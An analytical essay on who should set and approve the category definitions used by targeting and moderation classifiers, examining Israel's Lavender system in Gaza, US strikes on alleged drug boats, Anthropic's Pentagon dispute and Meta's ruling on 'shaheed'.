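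According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for other people with similar features. A 2021 book about such machines, written by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 according to Abraham, gives examples of useful features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are all proxies, and some become less reliable in a war. One officer pointed out that people in Gaza were changing phones all the time, losing them or giving them to relatives.

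### Four reported changes

Before the war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it was prepared to kill at home, even if civilians were with him. Officers had to collect evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, get his address and find out when he was there. The list held a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of the military wing a human target, whatever his rank.

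This first change affected whom the army would bomb in their homes more than who counted as a fighter. An officer called A. told Abraham that killing any Hamas soldier was clearly lawful, but he objected to how many civilians the army was willing to kill along with one. Two sources put that number at up to 15 or 20 for a junior member. But the new policy meant the army needed tens of thousands of names, and Israel had not routinely tracked junior members. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," said B., a senior officer who used Lavender.

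The second change concerns the labels. A source who had worked with the military's data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when it trained Lavender, applying it to civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants, and he saw that the harm would spread beyond them. A classifier that learns from rescue workers' phone records as examples of militancy will give high ratings to other civilians who make similar calls. Such errors are systematic, as the Lieber Institute points out in discussing Lavender's shifting definitions, so they don't cancel out across a large population. The source gave no date for the training, so the category may have been wide from the start rather than widened during the war.

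B. described the third change, which was in how broadly the army defined an operative. The number of people Lavender marked kept changing, he said, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army used a broader definition, Lavender began marking civil defence staff and police officers, who in his view helped the Hamas government without really endangering soldiers. Another source said that Lavender marked some minors; operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition". A third source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, is an operative, and the legal tests differ on much the same cases.

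The fourth change was to the rating threshold. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

B.'s account does not separate the third and fourth changes, which work differently. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known operatives less closely. Broadening the definition changes who counts as a known operative, but it has no effect on a trained system until someone alters the labels, features or rules. If police and civil defence staff were already in the training data, a lower threshold alone could have added more of them to the list. B. may have taken this for a broader definition even if nobody had changed it.

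The size of the list would not have revealed any widening of the category either. In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast from late 2025, Abraham recalls a source who spoke of 40,000 suspected Hamas militants. A list of 37,000 would have looked about right to anyone who had that figure in mind, regardless of who was on it.

### The 90% accuracy check

Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had selected someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

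The 90% figure measures precision, not how many militants Lavender missed. The sample of 300 people was large enough to estimate precision to within three or four percentage points. If the sample was representative and the staff who checked it made no mistakes, between about 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked.

It is much less clear what the 90% measured. Abraham first describes it as accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Later he writes that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing, which is a narrower category than affiliation. If 90% of the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but one in five of those people worked only for its civilian offices, then 72% of the sample belonged to the military wing. The inconsistency may come from loose wording by Abraham or his sources, and the staff who did the check may have had a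 precise standard. But the army reportedly relied on this figure when it let officers stop examining individual cases, and 72% would have been a much weaker basis for that decision.

Defining an operative as a "member of the military wing" would not settle how the checkers recognised one. Abraham lists police and civil defence workers among the people Lavender flagged by mistake, but his source on the data science team says that civil defence workers were labelled as operatives in the training data. A checker who followed those labels would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as correct, while one who followed the army's stated legal definition would probably have counted the same person as an error. Abraham does not report which standard the checkers used. If they used the training labels, their check had the same blind spot as the housing office's.

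The result could also go out of date quickly. Suppose 1,000 people score above the threshold on the day of the check, and 900 of them are militants. Another 1,000 score just below it, and 600 of them are militants. If the army lowers the threshold to include the second group, precision over the whole list falls to 75%, but the only recorded figure is still 90%. Abraham mentions no second check after the threshold moved.

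B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The reasoning was that the military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The check could not catch a civilian man listed by mistake, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff also checked afterwards whom a strike had killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham reports that, to save time, the army dropped this procedure for junior suspects marked by AI. Officers often did not know whether the intended target had died, let alone whether he had been a militant. The army therefore lost the most obvious way to learn that the 90% accuracy figure no longer held.

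B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A machine with a known error rate may well be safer than a grieving soldier with an unknown one. But comparing them requires error rates for both, measured on the same cases and under the same definition of "Hamas operative", and Abraham's sources give one only for the machine.

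### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to a longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, a person's presence in the database is never enough by itself to make them a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

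Under the statement's definition, analysts may designate people whom they identify as members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", or people who take a direct part in hostilities. The military told the Guardian that its legal practice and policy on this point did not change during the war. That is compatible with the first reported change, because the army could have regarded junior members as lawful targets all along but previously chosen not to bomb them at home.

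If analysts independently checked every case against that definition, loose labels inside Lavender would have wasted their time but not determined who died. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether those checks took place. The military describes what its rules require, which doesn't show whether people followed them. Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war.

The denial that the army tries to predict who is a militant is harder to accept as stated. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to lists of known militants, and said that the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, while stressing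 that people make the final decisions. Abraham does not report that the colonel named Lavender, so he may have meant another system, but the one he described does predict who is a militant.

The military's account also doesn't rule out a loose definition of "operative". The military says in its longer statement that Lavender and a similar tool for buildings draw on sources that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized", so someone sorted people, or information about them, before the database combined it. The military describes the contents as data on "operatives in terror organizations" but doesn't define that phrase, which could include or exclude a ministry employee.

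### The argument over the evidence

*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), by the Israeli legal researchers Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defends the army's use of these tools. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher who contrasts their argument with the press reports, summarises them as saying that the tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations in a target room. Mimran adds that the reviewers sometimes reject a proposed target and send it back.

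Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks both accounts can be largely true. The military describes what it built the tools to do and how the process should work, while the officers describe how people used them under pressure. To show the pressure, he cites the air force's announcements of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or about 36 an hour, and guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to assess them at any one time. Those figures are good evidence of haste but weak evidence about Lavender, because the 100 hours ended more than a week before the army reportedly gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists, and the count of targets included places as well as people.

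Brian Cox, an academic who spent seven years as a military lawyer and took part in thousands of target reviews, replied to Elliott in the comments. He argued that trained commanders can follow the law without a lawyer reading every file, so a shortage of lawyers proves little. He also rejected Elliott's view that a firewall should separate intelligence staff from those who plan strikes, because in his experience the two do better work together. His main objection was that Elliott accused an army of taking collective revenge on civilians based on hearsay from sources whose reliability readers couldn't judge. Cox thought it just as reasonable to conclude from the facts that the military cares about the law and uses technology to apply it better.

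Elliott replied that people with this kind of information have good reasons to stay anonymous, and that much of what they said matches the military's own statements. He is right about the general picture, since both sides agree that Lavender assembles intelligence about suspected militants and that a person takes part before a strike. That agreement does not cover the training data, the broader definition or the lower threshold. Cox's caution therefore applies most strongly to these claims, which matter most here, though Cox gave no specific reason to think them false.

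The table separates them by how many people describe each one.

| Reported change | Who describes it to Abraham | The Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Every member of the military wing became a human target | Several sources | Any member is a lawful target, and the policy did not change |
| The training data included ministry staff and civil defence workers | One source who worked with the data science team | No specific answer in its published replies; denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
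| The definition of an operative was at times broader | B. | Targets must meet the legal definition |
| The threshold fell on days without targets | B. | The tools do not generate or select targets |

In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Noah Sylvia warns that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them. He still thinks the large number of targets supports the view that people did not thoroughly analyse each one. He adds that even a tool that only finds correlations needs analysts who understand how it links a person to a group. Human Rights Watch (2024) had a similar problem of access, and based its account of the army's digital tools on public statements, press reports, interviews, and material the military had itself published, some of it apparently by mistake.

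In the +972 podcast, Abraham says that the New York Times later confirmed the permission to kill up to 20 civilians with a low-ranking suspect. He also says that Microsoft confirmed his later report that Unit 8200 had stored a huge collection of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and that the company cut off the unit's access to the technology. Neither confirmation covers the labels, the threshold or the 90% check. Abraham says he wants at least three sources, and often more, for a serious claim that rests only on testimony. The published article cites fewer than three for the changes to the labels and threshold, though others may have supported them in private. Israel's military censor reviews such articles before publication, and the law forbids the magazine to reveal any cuts, so censorship could be one reason the article lacks detail about Lavender's definition.

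The testimony makes it likely that Lavender rated people and that officers often relied on its ratings with little scrutiny. The claims that its training labels included civilians and that its threshold changed with demand for targets are both plausible, but they rest on much weaker evidence.

### How pressure widens a category without an order

None of Abraham's sources describes an order to treat police officers as fighters, but B. describes superiors who shouted for more targets. That pressure could be enough to widen the category. Suppose a unit using the invented list from the accuracy check has to supply 200 names a day. After five days it has used up the 1,000 people above the threshold. On the sixth morning it can report a shortfall, spend time looking for better evidence, or take names from the next group down. Only the last option meets the demand that day. If the unit controls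 the threshold, it can lower it without permission, and nobody involved has to think of this as changing who counts as an operative.

The officer's superiors notice a missing name by the end of the day, but they may never notice a wrong one, particularly after the army stopped checking whom its strikes on junior suspects had killed. Only the missing name gets him into trouble, so he can believe in the official definition and still gradually move away from it.

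Approving targets quickly from a ranked list also removes most of the occasions on which anyone would ask whether a man fits the category. An officer who has to assemble evidence against one man must ask this at some point, and a doubtful case will hold him up. According to the Guardian's sources, as quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people had previously discussed each target and a legal adviser had signed it off. The book by the commander of Unit 8200 calls human staff a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, but those staff also applied the definition.

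Control over who was targeted was reportedly split between different groups of officers. Elliott notes that, according to the newspapers' sources, Unit 8200 set Lavender's parameters and loosened them in the first weeks. Officers elsewhere decided which names went into Where's Daddy?, a system that sent an alert when a marked person entered his home. One of them told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect he thought it a serious decision, and he said that such decisions were not made at high levels. All 1,200 may already have been on Lavender's list. If so, he did not change who counted as an operative, but he enlarged the group whom the army was actively waiting to kill.

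### When clear examples become rare

Psychologists have found that people can also widen a category without meaning to, and without any quota. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell gradually to 6% for one group and stayed at half for the other. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or offered them money to resist it. In similar experiments, participants began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare.

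The effect also appears in judgments of body weight. Dolan (2022) reports on experiments by Sean Devine of McGill University and his colleagues, in which an excess of thin bodies changed what participants considered a normal weight for a woman. But in visual search, such as looking for weapons in bag scans, people usually become stricter when targets are rare, and they miss more of them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced this difference largely to feedback. Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right grew stricter as targets became rare, while those who got no feedback grew looser.

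That result makes the abandoned checks in Gaza look more important, since analysts who never learn whom a strike killed are like the participants who got no feedback. The comparison is limited, because the participants had no superior shouting at them and judged simple images that carried no consequences. B. also knew that the threshold was lower, whereas Levari's participants changed their standard without intending to. A trained classifier doesn't shift in this way, because it gives the same phone records the same rating however few militants remain, until someone changes the model or the data. The experiments are more relevant to the people who work with the classifier, such as an analyst who labels a long run of doubtful files or checks a sample after the obvious cases have gone. Abraham's sources don't describe this happening, but the experiments do show that honest intentions, a warning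 and a financial incentive may not be enough to keep a definition steady.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) examines whether the effect is universal or depends on context, and discusses its implications for AI. Whether a language model that labels cases shows the effect may depend largely on how a developer runs it. A model that receives each case in a fresh prompt cannot adjust to how rare earlier examples were, because it has no record of them. It can adjust if it works through hundreds of cases in one conversation. A developer could test for this by giving the model the same doubtful cases after a run with many clear examples and after a run with few.

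### Pressure to narrow a category

Shortages and outside pressure can also make an army strike fewer kinds of people. By the time of Abraham's investigation, the Israeli military had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes. Abraham attributes this partly to American pressure. Most homes in Gaza had also been damaged or destroyed, and almost the whole population had moved, so it was harder to link a suspect to an address. An officer called E. added that the army was saving munitions in case of war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

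The wish to save bombs had limited the effect of the wider category even earlier. When Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff, B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, which suggests that officers passed over at least some of the people it marked. Such restraint can be short-lived, as the British police's higher threshold for face recognition was. The Israeli officers' restraint depended on the supply of bombs and the patience of an ally. Abraham doesn't report how many people they passed over, or that anyone removed the civil defence staff from Lavender's training data.

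## Deciding who may set the definition

The Israeli officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. To avoid this, an organisation has to name a definition owner, the person or body with authority to approve a category definition and any change to it. The candidates include the unit that uses the system, its lawyers, the government, the legislature, the courts, the company that supplied the system and an independent board. In recent disputes, each has set a definition, tried to set one, or tried to restrain someone else who had set one.

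### The operating unit and its lawyers

The unit that runs a classifier sees the difficult cases first. An analyst who listens to intercepted calls all day will notice long before a minister does that militants have stopped changing phones, or that they now send messages through ambulance crews. Nobody is likely to write a workable definition without the unit's help. The unit also usually controls the labels, the rule for doubtful cases and the threshold, so it can act on what it notices, but it can also widen the category without asking anyone.

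Military lawyers are in a better position to object because they know the law and often have the clearance to read individual files, but more senior officials can overrule them. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the human rights group WOLA that strongly opposes the American strikes on alleged drug boats, describes how this happened to Colonel Paul Meagher. He was the top lawyer at Southern Command, which runs US military operations in most of Latin America, and commanders normally give great weight to the opinion of a lawyer in that post. He raised legal concerns before the first strike, but more senior officials, including some at the Justice Department, overruled him.

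The administration had already reduced the power of lawyers like Meagher. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the army and the air force, saying he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". That month President Trump also ordered everyone in the executive branch to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. Under that order, a military lawyer can still warn a commander but cannot insist on a narrower reading of the law than the attorney general's.

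Lawyers may also review the rule and the individual file without seeing how the system connects them. A lawyer who approves the wording "member of an armed group's fighting forces" may never learn that the data team labelled civil defence workers as members.

### The executive and the strikes on alleged drug boats

Ministers and presidents have a stronger claim than any officer to decide whom a state may kill, because voters can remove them, the intelligence agencies report to them, and they can hold scattered units to a single definition. How carefully they decide depends a good deal on who else has to agree. Very few people had to agree in the American campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

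On 25 July 2025 Trump signed a classified directive authorising military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. According to *Opinion & Order*, Judge Paul Engelmayer's (2026) ruling in a lawsuit over the military campaign's secret legal basis, Hegseth authorised lethal strikes on suspected drug vessels on 5 August, and the first strike came on 2 September. Three days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, issued a secret opinion on the president's authority to order such strikes. Isacson and Walsh cite press accounts that the opinion set out the conclusions of eight lawyers and officials, four of them political appointees, who had met on 21 July.

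The strikes had killed at least 248 people by 5 December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*. The previous strike, on 30 November, was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). News agencies' totals differ by a few deaths.

Congress learned the definition in pieces. In early October 2025 the administration notified it that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the suspected smugglers were "unlawful combatants", a category that the Israeli Supreme Court had declined to recognise in 2006. The administration called the cartels "designated terrorist organizations", a phrase officials had used before without clearly defining it, according to The Intercept's *Trump Administration Conjures Up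 New "Terrorist" Designation to Justify Killing Civilians*. One defence official called the phrase "meaningless". The legal opinion has a list of 24 such groups attached, which the administration has not published. Officials gave some of the names, including the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and the Colombian guerrilla army ELN, to reporters for The Intercept's *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 "Designated Terrorist Organizations"*.

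Officials described the rule for individuals at a briefing for members of the House of Representatives on 30 October. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended, recounted the briefing in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*. She said the officials told her that they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat and "just need to show a connection to a DTO or affiliate" (DTO is the new label's abbreviation). Without such a connection, the authorities would stop the boat and treat the matter as law enforcement. Jacobs learned little about what counted as a connection. This is one person's account of a closed meeting, but Engelmayer notes similar reports about Hegseth's order of 5 August.

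Under this rule, once the military connects a boat to a listed group or an affiliate, everyone on board falls into the category, including a passenger or a fisherman hired for one trip. By contrast, even the broadest legal test for who counts as a fighter depends on something about the individual.

#### The administration's argument

The opinion is still secret, so Isacson and Walsh reconstruct its reasoning from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. In their account, the government's lawyers argue that the cartels are trying to kill Americans and destabilise allied governments, and sell drugs to pay for this campaign. The lawyers conclude that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, that it may destroy the cocaine that finances them, and that anyone who dies on the boat is either an enemy casualty or a civilian killed incidentally. They add that Congress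 does not have to approve the strikes, because they are too limited in scope and duration to count as "hostilities". Trump has also invoked his constitutional powers as commander in chief and the right of self-defence.

Much of this reasoning would be familiar if its first step were sound. A government at war may attack enemy forces without arresting them first, and often doesn't know their names. Isacson and Walsh accept that some groups, such as the ELN, use drug money to pay for a political war. But that war is mainly with the Colombian state.

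#### The lawyers' objections

Most of the lawyers who object dispute the first step, the claim that an armed conflict exists. An armed conflict with a group that is not a state requires prolonged, intense violence between the two sides, and the group must be organised enough to fight. Drug cartels generally avoid fighting the United States because it would ruin their business. Some experts doubt that one listed group, the Cártel de los Soles, has a leadership, and describe it as a system of corruption among Venezuelan officials. Without an armed conflict, the tests for who counts as a fighter don't apply. Smugglers are then civilians suspected of a crime, and the state may use lethal force against them only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life.

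Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer who advised on such killings, and Brian Finucane, who worked on the laws of war at the State Department, take this view. John Yoo, a supporter of wide presidential power who wrote the Bush administration's memos defending harsh interrogation, is also critical, saying that "there has to be a line between crime and war".

The government's position also looks inconsistent. The government relies on an armed conflict to justify the killing, but denies that there are hostilities when Congress asks for a vote. Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June 2026 that the presence of drugs on board is not one of the three secret criteria for choosing a boat, though the military would presumably check for cocaine if that were the target.

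Six officials told The Intercept they were highly confident that most or all of the boats had carried drugs. The Associated Press investigated nine of the dead and found that they had been smuggling. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver and a local crime boss, and most were on their first or second trip. The military may therefore have identified smugglers fairly accurately. Better intelligence would not settle the argument, because the lawyers object to the definition that treats a smuggler as a combatant.

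None of these accounts reports that a classifier chose the boats. Officials describe information from human sources and intercepted communications. The case is still relevant to classifiers because the military could train one to apply the same rule, with "connected to a listed group or affiliate" as the label.

#### Why the executive was a weak check

A minister can restrain a unit that wants more targets only if the minister is somewhat independent of it. Isacson and Walsh count 63 announced strikes up to mid-July 2026. The government said that Trump directed 19 of them and Hegseth 14, so the two men who authorised the category also directed more than half of the strikes.

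No court tested the label on the few people who lived, either. American forces rescued three survivors and sent them home, where they face no charges. Jacobs said officials admitted that they could not meet the standard of evidence needed to hold or try survivors. Some officials suspected that the government didn't want to expose its sources in court, which is plausible. Three people are also too few to reveal an error rate. But without a court, the executive branch defined the category, applied it and judged the results. Jacobs also had the impression that the military was collecting hardly any evidence after a strike.

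### Legislatures, treaties and courts

A legislature can set a definition in public and make it hard to change quickly. Its members have no daily target to meet, and people who may fall into the category can at least read the definition. But legislators tend to write in general terms. The 2011 law on detention did not define "substantially supported", which left officials and judges to decide what it meant in practice.

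Members of Congress also depend on the executive to tell them what it is doing. Jacobs sits on the House subcommittee that oversees intelligence and special operations, but at the end of October 2025 she had seen neither the legal opinion nor the list of groups. The administration withdrew the military lawyers who were due to attend her briefing. American law gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised, and Isacson and Walsh calculate that this period ended on 3 November 2025. Three days later the Senate voted 51 to 49 against advancing a resolution to stop an attack on Venezuela. The resolution covered only hostilities within or against Venezuela, so it would not have settled the question of the boats even if it had passed.

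A treaty has the further advantage in war that neither side wrote it for the present enemy, but it is also the slowest instrument. Nearly fifty years after the 1977 Protocols, states have still not agreed on a definition of direct participation in hostilities. Treaties and statutes are therefore most useful as outer limits that can rule out a category altogether, while someone else writes the codebook.

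Judges hear both sides, give reasons and gain nothing from a longer list of targets. The Israeli Supreme Court's 2006 ruling shows how much they can do. But a court can't act until someone sues, and people can't challenge a label if they don't know they are on a secret list or have already been killed.

Secrecy can delay the answer to even a preliminary question for more than a year. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups asked for the opinion on the boat strikes in October 2025 and sued that December. On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer ruled that the government had adopted the opinion as its "working law" and therefore could not withhold it as confidential legal advice or internal discussion. He did not decide whether a separate privilege for communications with the president protects it. That depends partly on how widely officials have shared the opinion, so he ordered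 the government to tell him who had seen it. The government asked him to withdraw the order, and on 27 October he refused, calling its arguments "baseless".

The ACLU filed a further argument against the privilege on 20 November (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*), and the judge had not yet decided whether to release the document. He has not ruled on whether the strikes are lawful, because the case is only about access to the opinion.

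Under the idea of working law, an agency may not apply a body of secret law while presenting it as mere advice. The same rule seems likely to cover a codebook that an agency uses to decide whom to flag, though Engelmayer didn't consider one. Even if a court agreed, the agency could still argue that the codebook was properly classified.

### The supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that builds a model knows better than its customers what the model does reliably. It also sets the model's starting categories, as Meta did with Llama Guard. But it may be unable to see the prompts, labels and cases on a customer's classified network, where its main power is to refuse certain uses in advance.

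Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do that with the US military. According to the appeals court's account of the dispute, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

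*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the government's case that an army should not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The government also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Both points have some force. A commander can't stop mid-operation to ask how a contractor interprets the word "autonomous", and a supplier that can alter a model after delivery can also change which cases it flags, perhaps without the customer noticing. Voters also did not choose Anthropic's executives to decide how the country fights.

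Two courts have ruled differently on two separate designations. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing.

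On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the appeals ruling stands for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

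Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions defines who counts as a fighter. As written, they would let an analyst use Claude to sort foreigners into "members" and "civilians" under almost any definition, as long as a person made the final decision to attack. The company was trying to control how the military used its product, which is a much less precise power than control over a category.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the definition of a fighter to whoever decides what is lawful. For the boat strikes, the Office of Legal Counsel decided that in an opinion that neither suppliers nor the public can read. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore agrees in advance to definitions it may never see. A supplier that rejects it can lose the contract, and the military can buy a different model. Refusal may still be right, but it protects people who would be classified as fighters only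 if other suppliers also refuse or if it leads a legislature to act.

### An independent board: Meta and the word "shaheed"

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its content decisions and pays for it through a trust. The Board's members are outside experts, and nobody judges them by how many posts Meta removes. In March 2024 they published an opinion on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Speakers of many languages also use it for victims of crimes, accidents and wars, and it is a common personal name.

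Meta's rule was to remove any post that applied the word "shaheed" to someone on its list of dangerous individuals. Meta treated the word as praise in every context, so a neutral news report of a listed person's death could break the rule. The company told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Its staff had reviewed the rule in 2020 without reaching agreement, and in 2023 Meta asked the Board for advice.

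The Board found the rule far too broad. It recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they broke another rule, for example by glorifying the person, or if they contained one of three signs of violence:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so;
- a reference to an event that Meta had designated, such as a terrorist attack.

In July 2024 Meta said it would lift the blanket ban and follow this approach. Its first tests suggested that the narrower rule still caught the most harmful posts.

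The opinion resolved an issue on which Meta's own staff had been stuck for years. The Board could hear from people who use the word, publish its reasons and oblige the company to answer in public. Its formal power was modest, because its decisions on individual posts bind Meta but its advice on policy does not. More than a year passed between Meta's request and the change.

The Board also had no control over who was on the list. Meta's published policy ties part of that list to the US government's terrorist designations, so a US official who designates a new group can extend the rule to more people even if Meta and the Board don't change its wording.

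A platform that rewrites a definition may still enforce the old one if it keeps using a classifier trained on the old labels. The Board seems to have recognized this problem, because it also asked Meta to explain how its classifiers predict violations and how it sets the thresholds for ignoring a post, sending it to a reviewer or removing it.

A board that reviewed military definitions would need security clearance and access to the labels. The closest existing American body is probably the Pentagon's inspector general, whose staff have that clearance and publish some of what they find. Their reports on the boat campaign confirmed that the military would not release the full list of groups. But inspectors general can't change definitions, and the president can fire them.

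### A workable division of powers

None of these candidates both knows the system well and is independent enough of its results. The practical answer is to let the people who understand the cases propose changes to a definition, but require someone else to approve them.

| Power | Who holds it | Limits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the outer limits | Legislature or treaty, with courts to interpret them | Nobody else may approve a wider category |
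| Propose a definition or a change | The operating unit, or anyone who finds a case that the definition handles badly | Proposers cannot approve their own proposals |
| Approve | One named senior official outside the unit, who is the definition owner | Must not direct individual strikes or answer for the number of flags |
| Veto | A legal adviser whom the definition owner cannot dismiss | Can block a change but cannot write one |
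| Refuse to supply | The company that built the system | Must state its restrictions in advance and must not alter the category unannounced |
| Receive notice | A legislative committee, an inspector general or independent board, and the public as far as security allows | Receives the actual wording and what it covers, with secret parts only for those who have clearance |

Besides the wording of the definition, the owner should approve the rule for doubtful cases, the labelling instructions, the proxies and the threshold, since the unit could otherwise widen the category through any of them. For the same reason, the legal adviser needs to see a sample of labelled cases as well as the wording.

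A housing office could use a much simpler process. The complaints team could propose a definition, a manager who has no complaints target to meet could approve it, and a tenants' group could receive a copy.

This arrangement can restrain a unit, and probably a minister, but it would not by itself have stopped the boat strikes, because the president authorised them and his administration overruled the lawyers who objected. It could have put the definition in front of all members of the relevant committees before the first strike, but only Congress or a court could then have acted on it.

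#### Why the unit should not approve its own definition

If superiors judge a unit by how many people it flags, the unit can raise that number at once by widening the definition. Its measured precision can stay the same, as the housing office's did, so the unit sees almost no downside. The change harms the people it newly includes in the category, who are rarely able to complain.

Organisations can also have an incentive to define a category narrowly. A department that has promised to reduce complaints will be tempted to narrow what counts as a complaint, and a platform that publishes the share of harmful posts its users see will be tempted to narrow what counts as harmful. Whether a wider or a narrower category does more damage depends on what happens to the people in it. Someone wrongly placed on a target list may die, while a patient left out of a programme of extra care may lose treatment.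 So the rule should prevent anyone who is judged by the count from approving the definition alone, whether they want the count to be high or low.

The unit should still be part of the discussion, because an outsider who never reads a case file could easily approve a definition that sounds careful but that no analyst can apply. The unit should write the first draft, explain which real cases prompted it, and be able to appeal if the owner rejects it.

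#### Whether outside approval is too slow in war

The arrangement above applies to the definition, which changes far less often than the list of targets, and one approved definition can cover thousands of decisions. Commanders will object that an enemy changes its methods faster than a committee can meet. They are right about individual strikes, because an outside body would be a poor judge of whether to fire at a particular vehicle in the next ten minutes.

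Waiting also leaves soldiers less exposed than the objection implies. Every competing definition covers a person who is firing a rocket or planting a bomb, so soldiers can respond to an attack while a proposal is pending. The delay affects people whom the army wants to attack because of their membership or supporting role, often at home and at a time it chooses. The drawback is that some of those people may be dangerous and may move out of reach.

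In the boat campaign, an outside adviser and a congressional committee could have read a definition before the first strike without delaying anything. Trump signed his directive 39 days before that strike, and Hegseth's order came 28 days before it. The lawyers' group had met even earlier.

The first weeks of the war in Gaza are a harder case, because a rule that required months of consultation would probably have failed so soon after the attack of 7 October.

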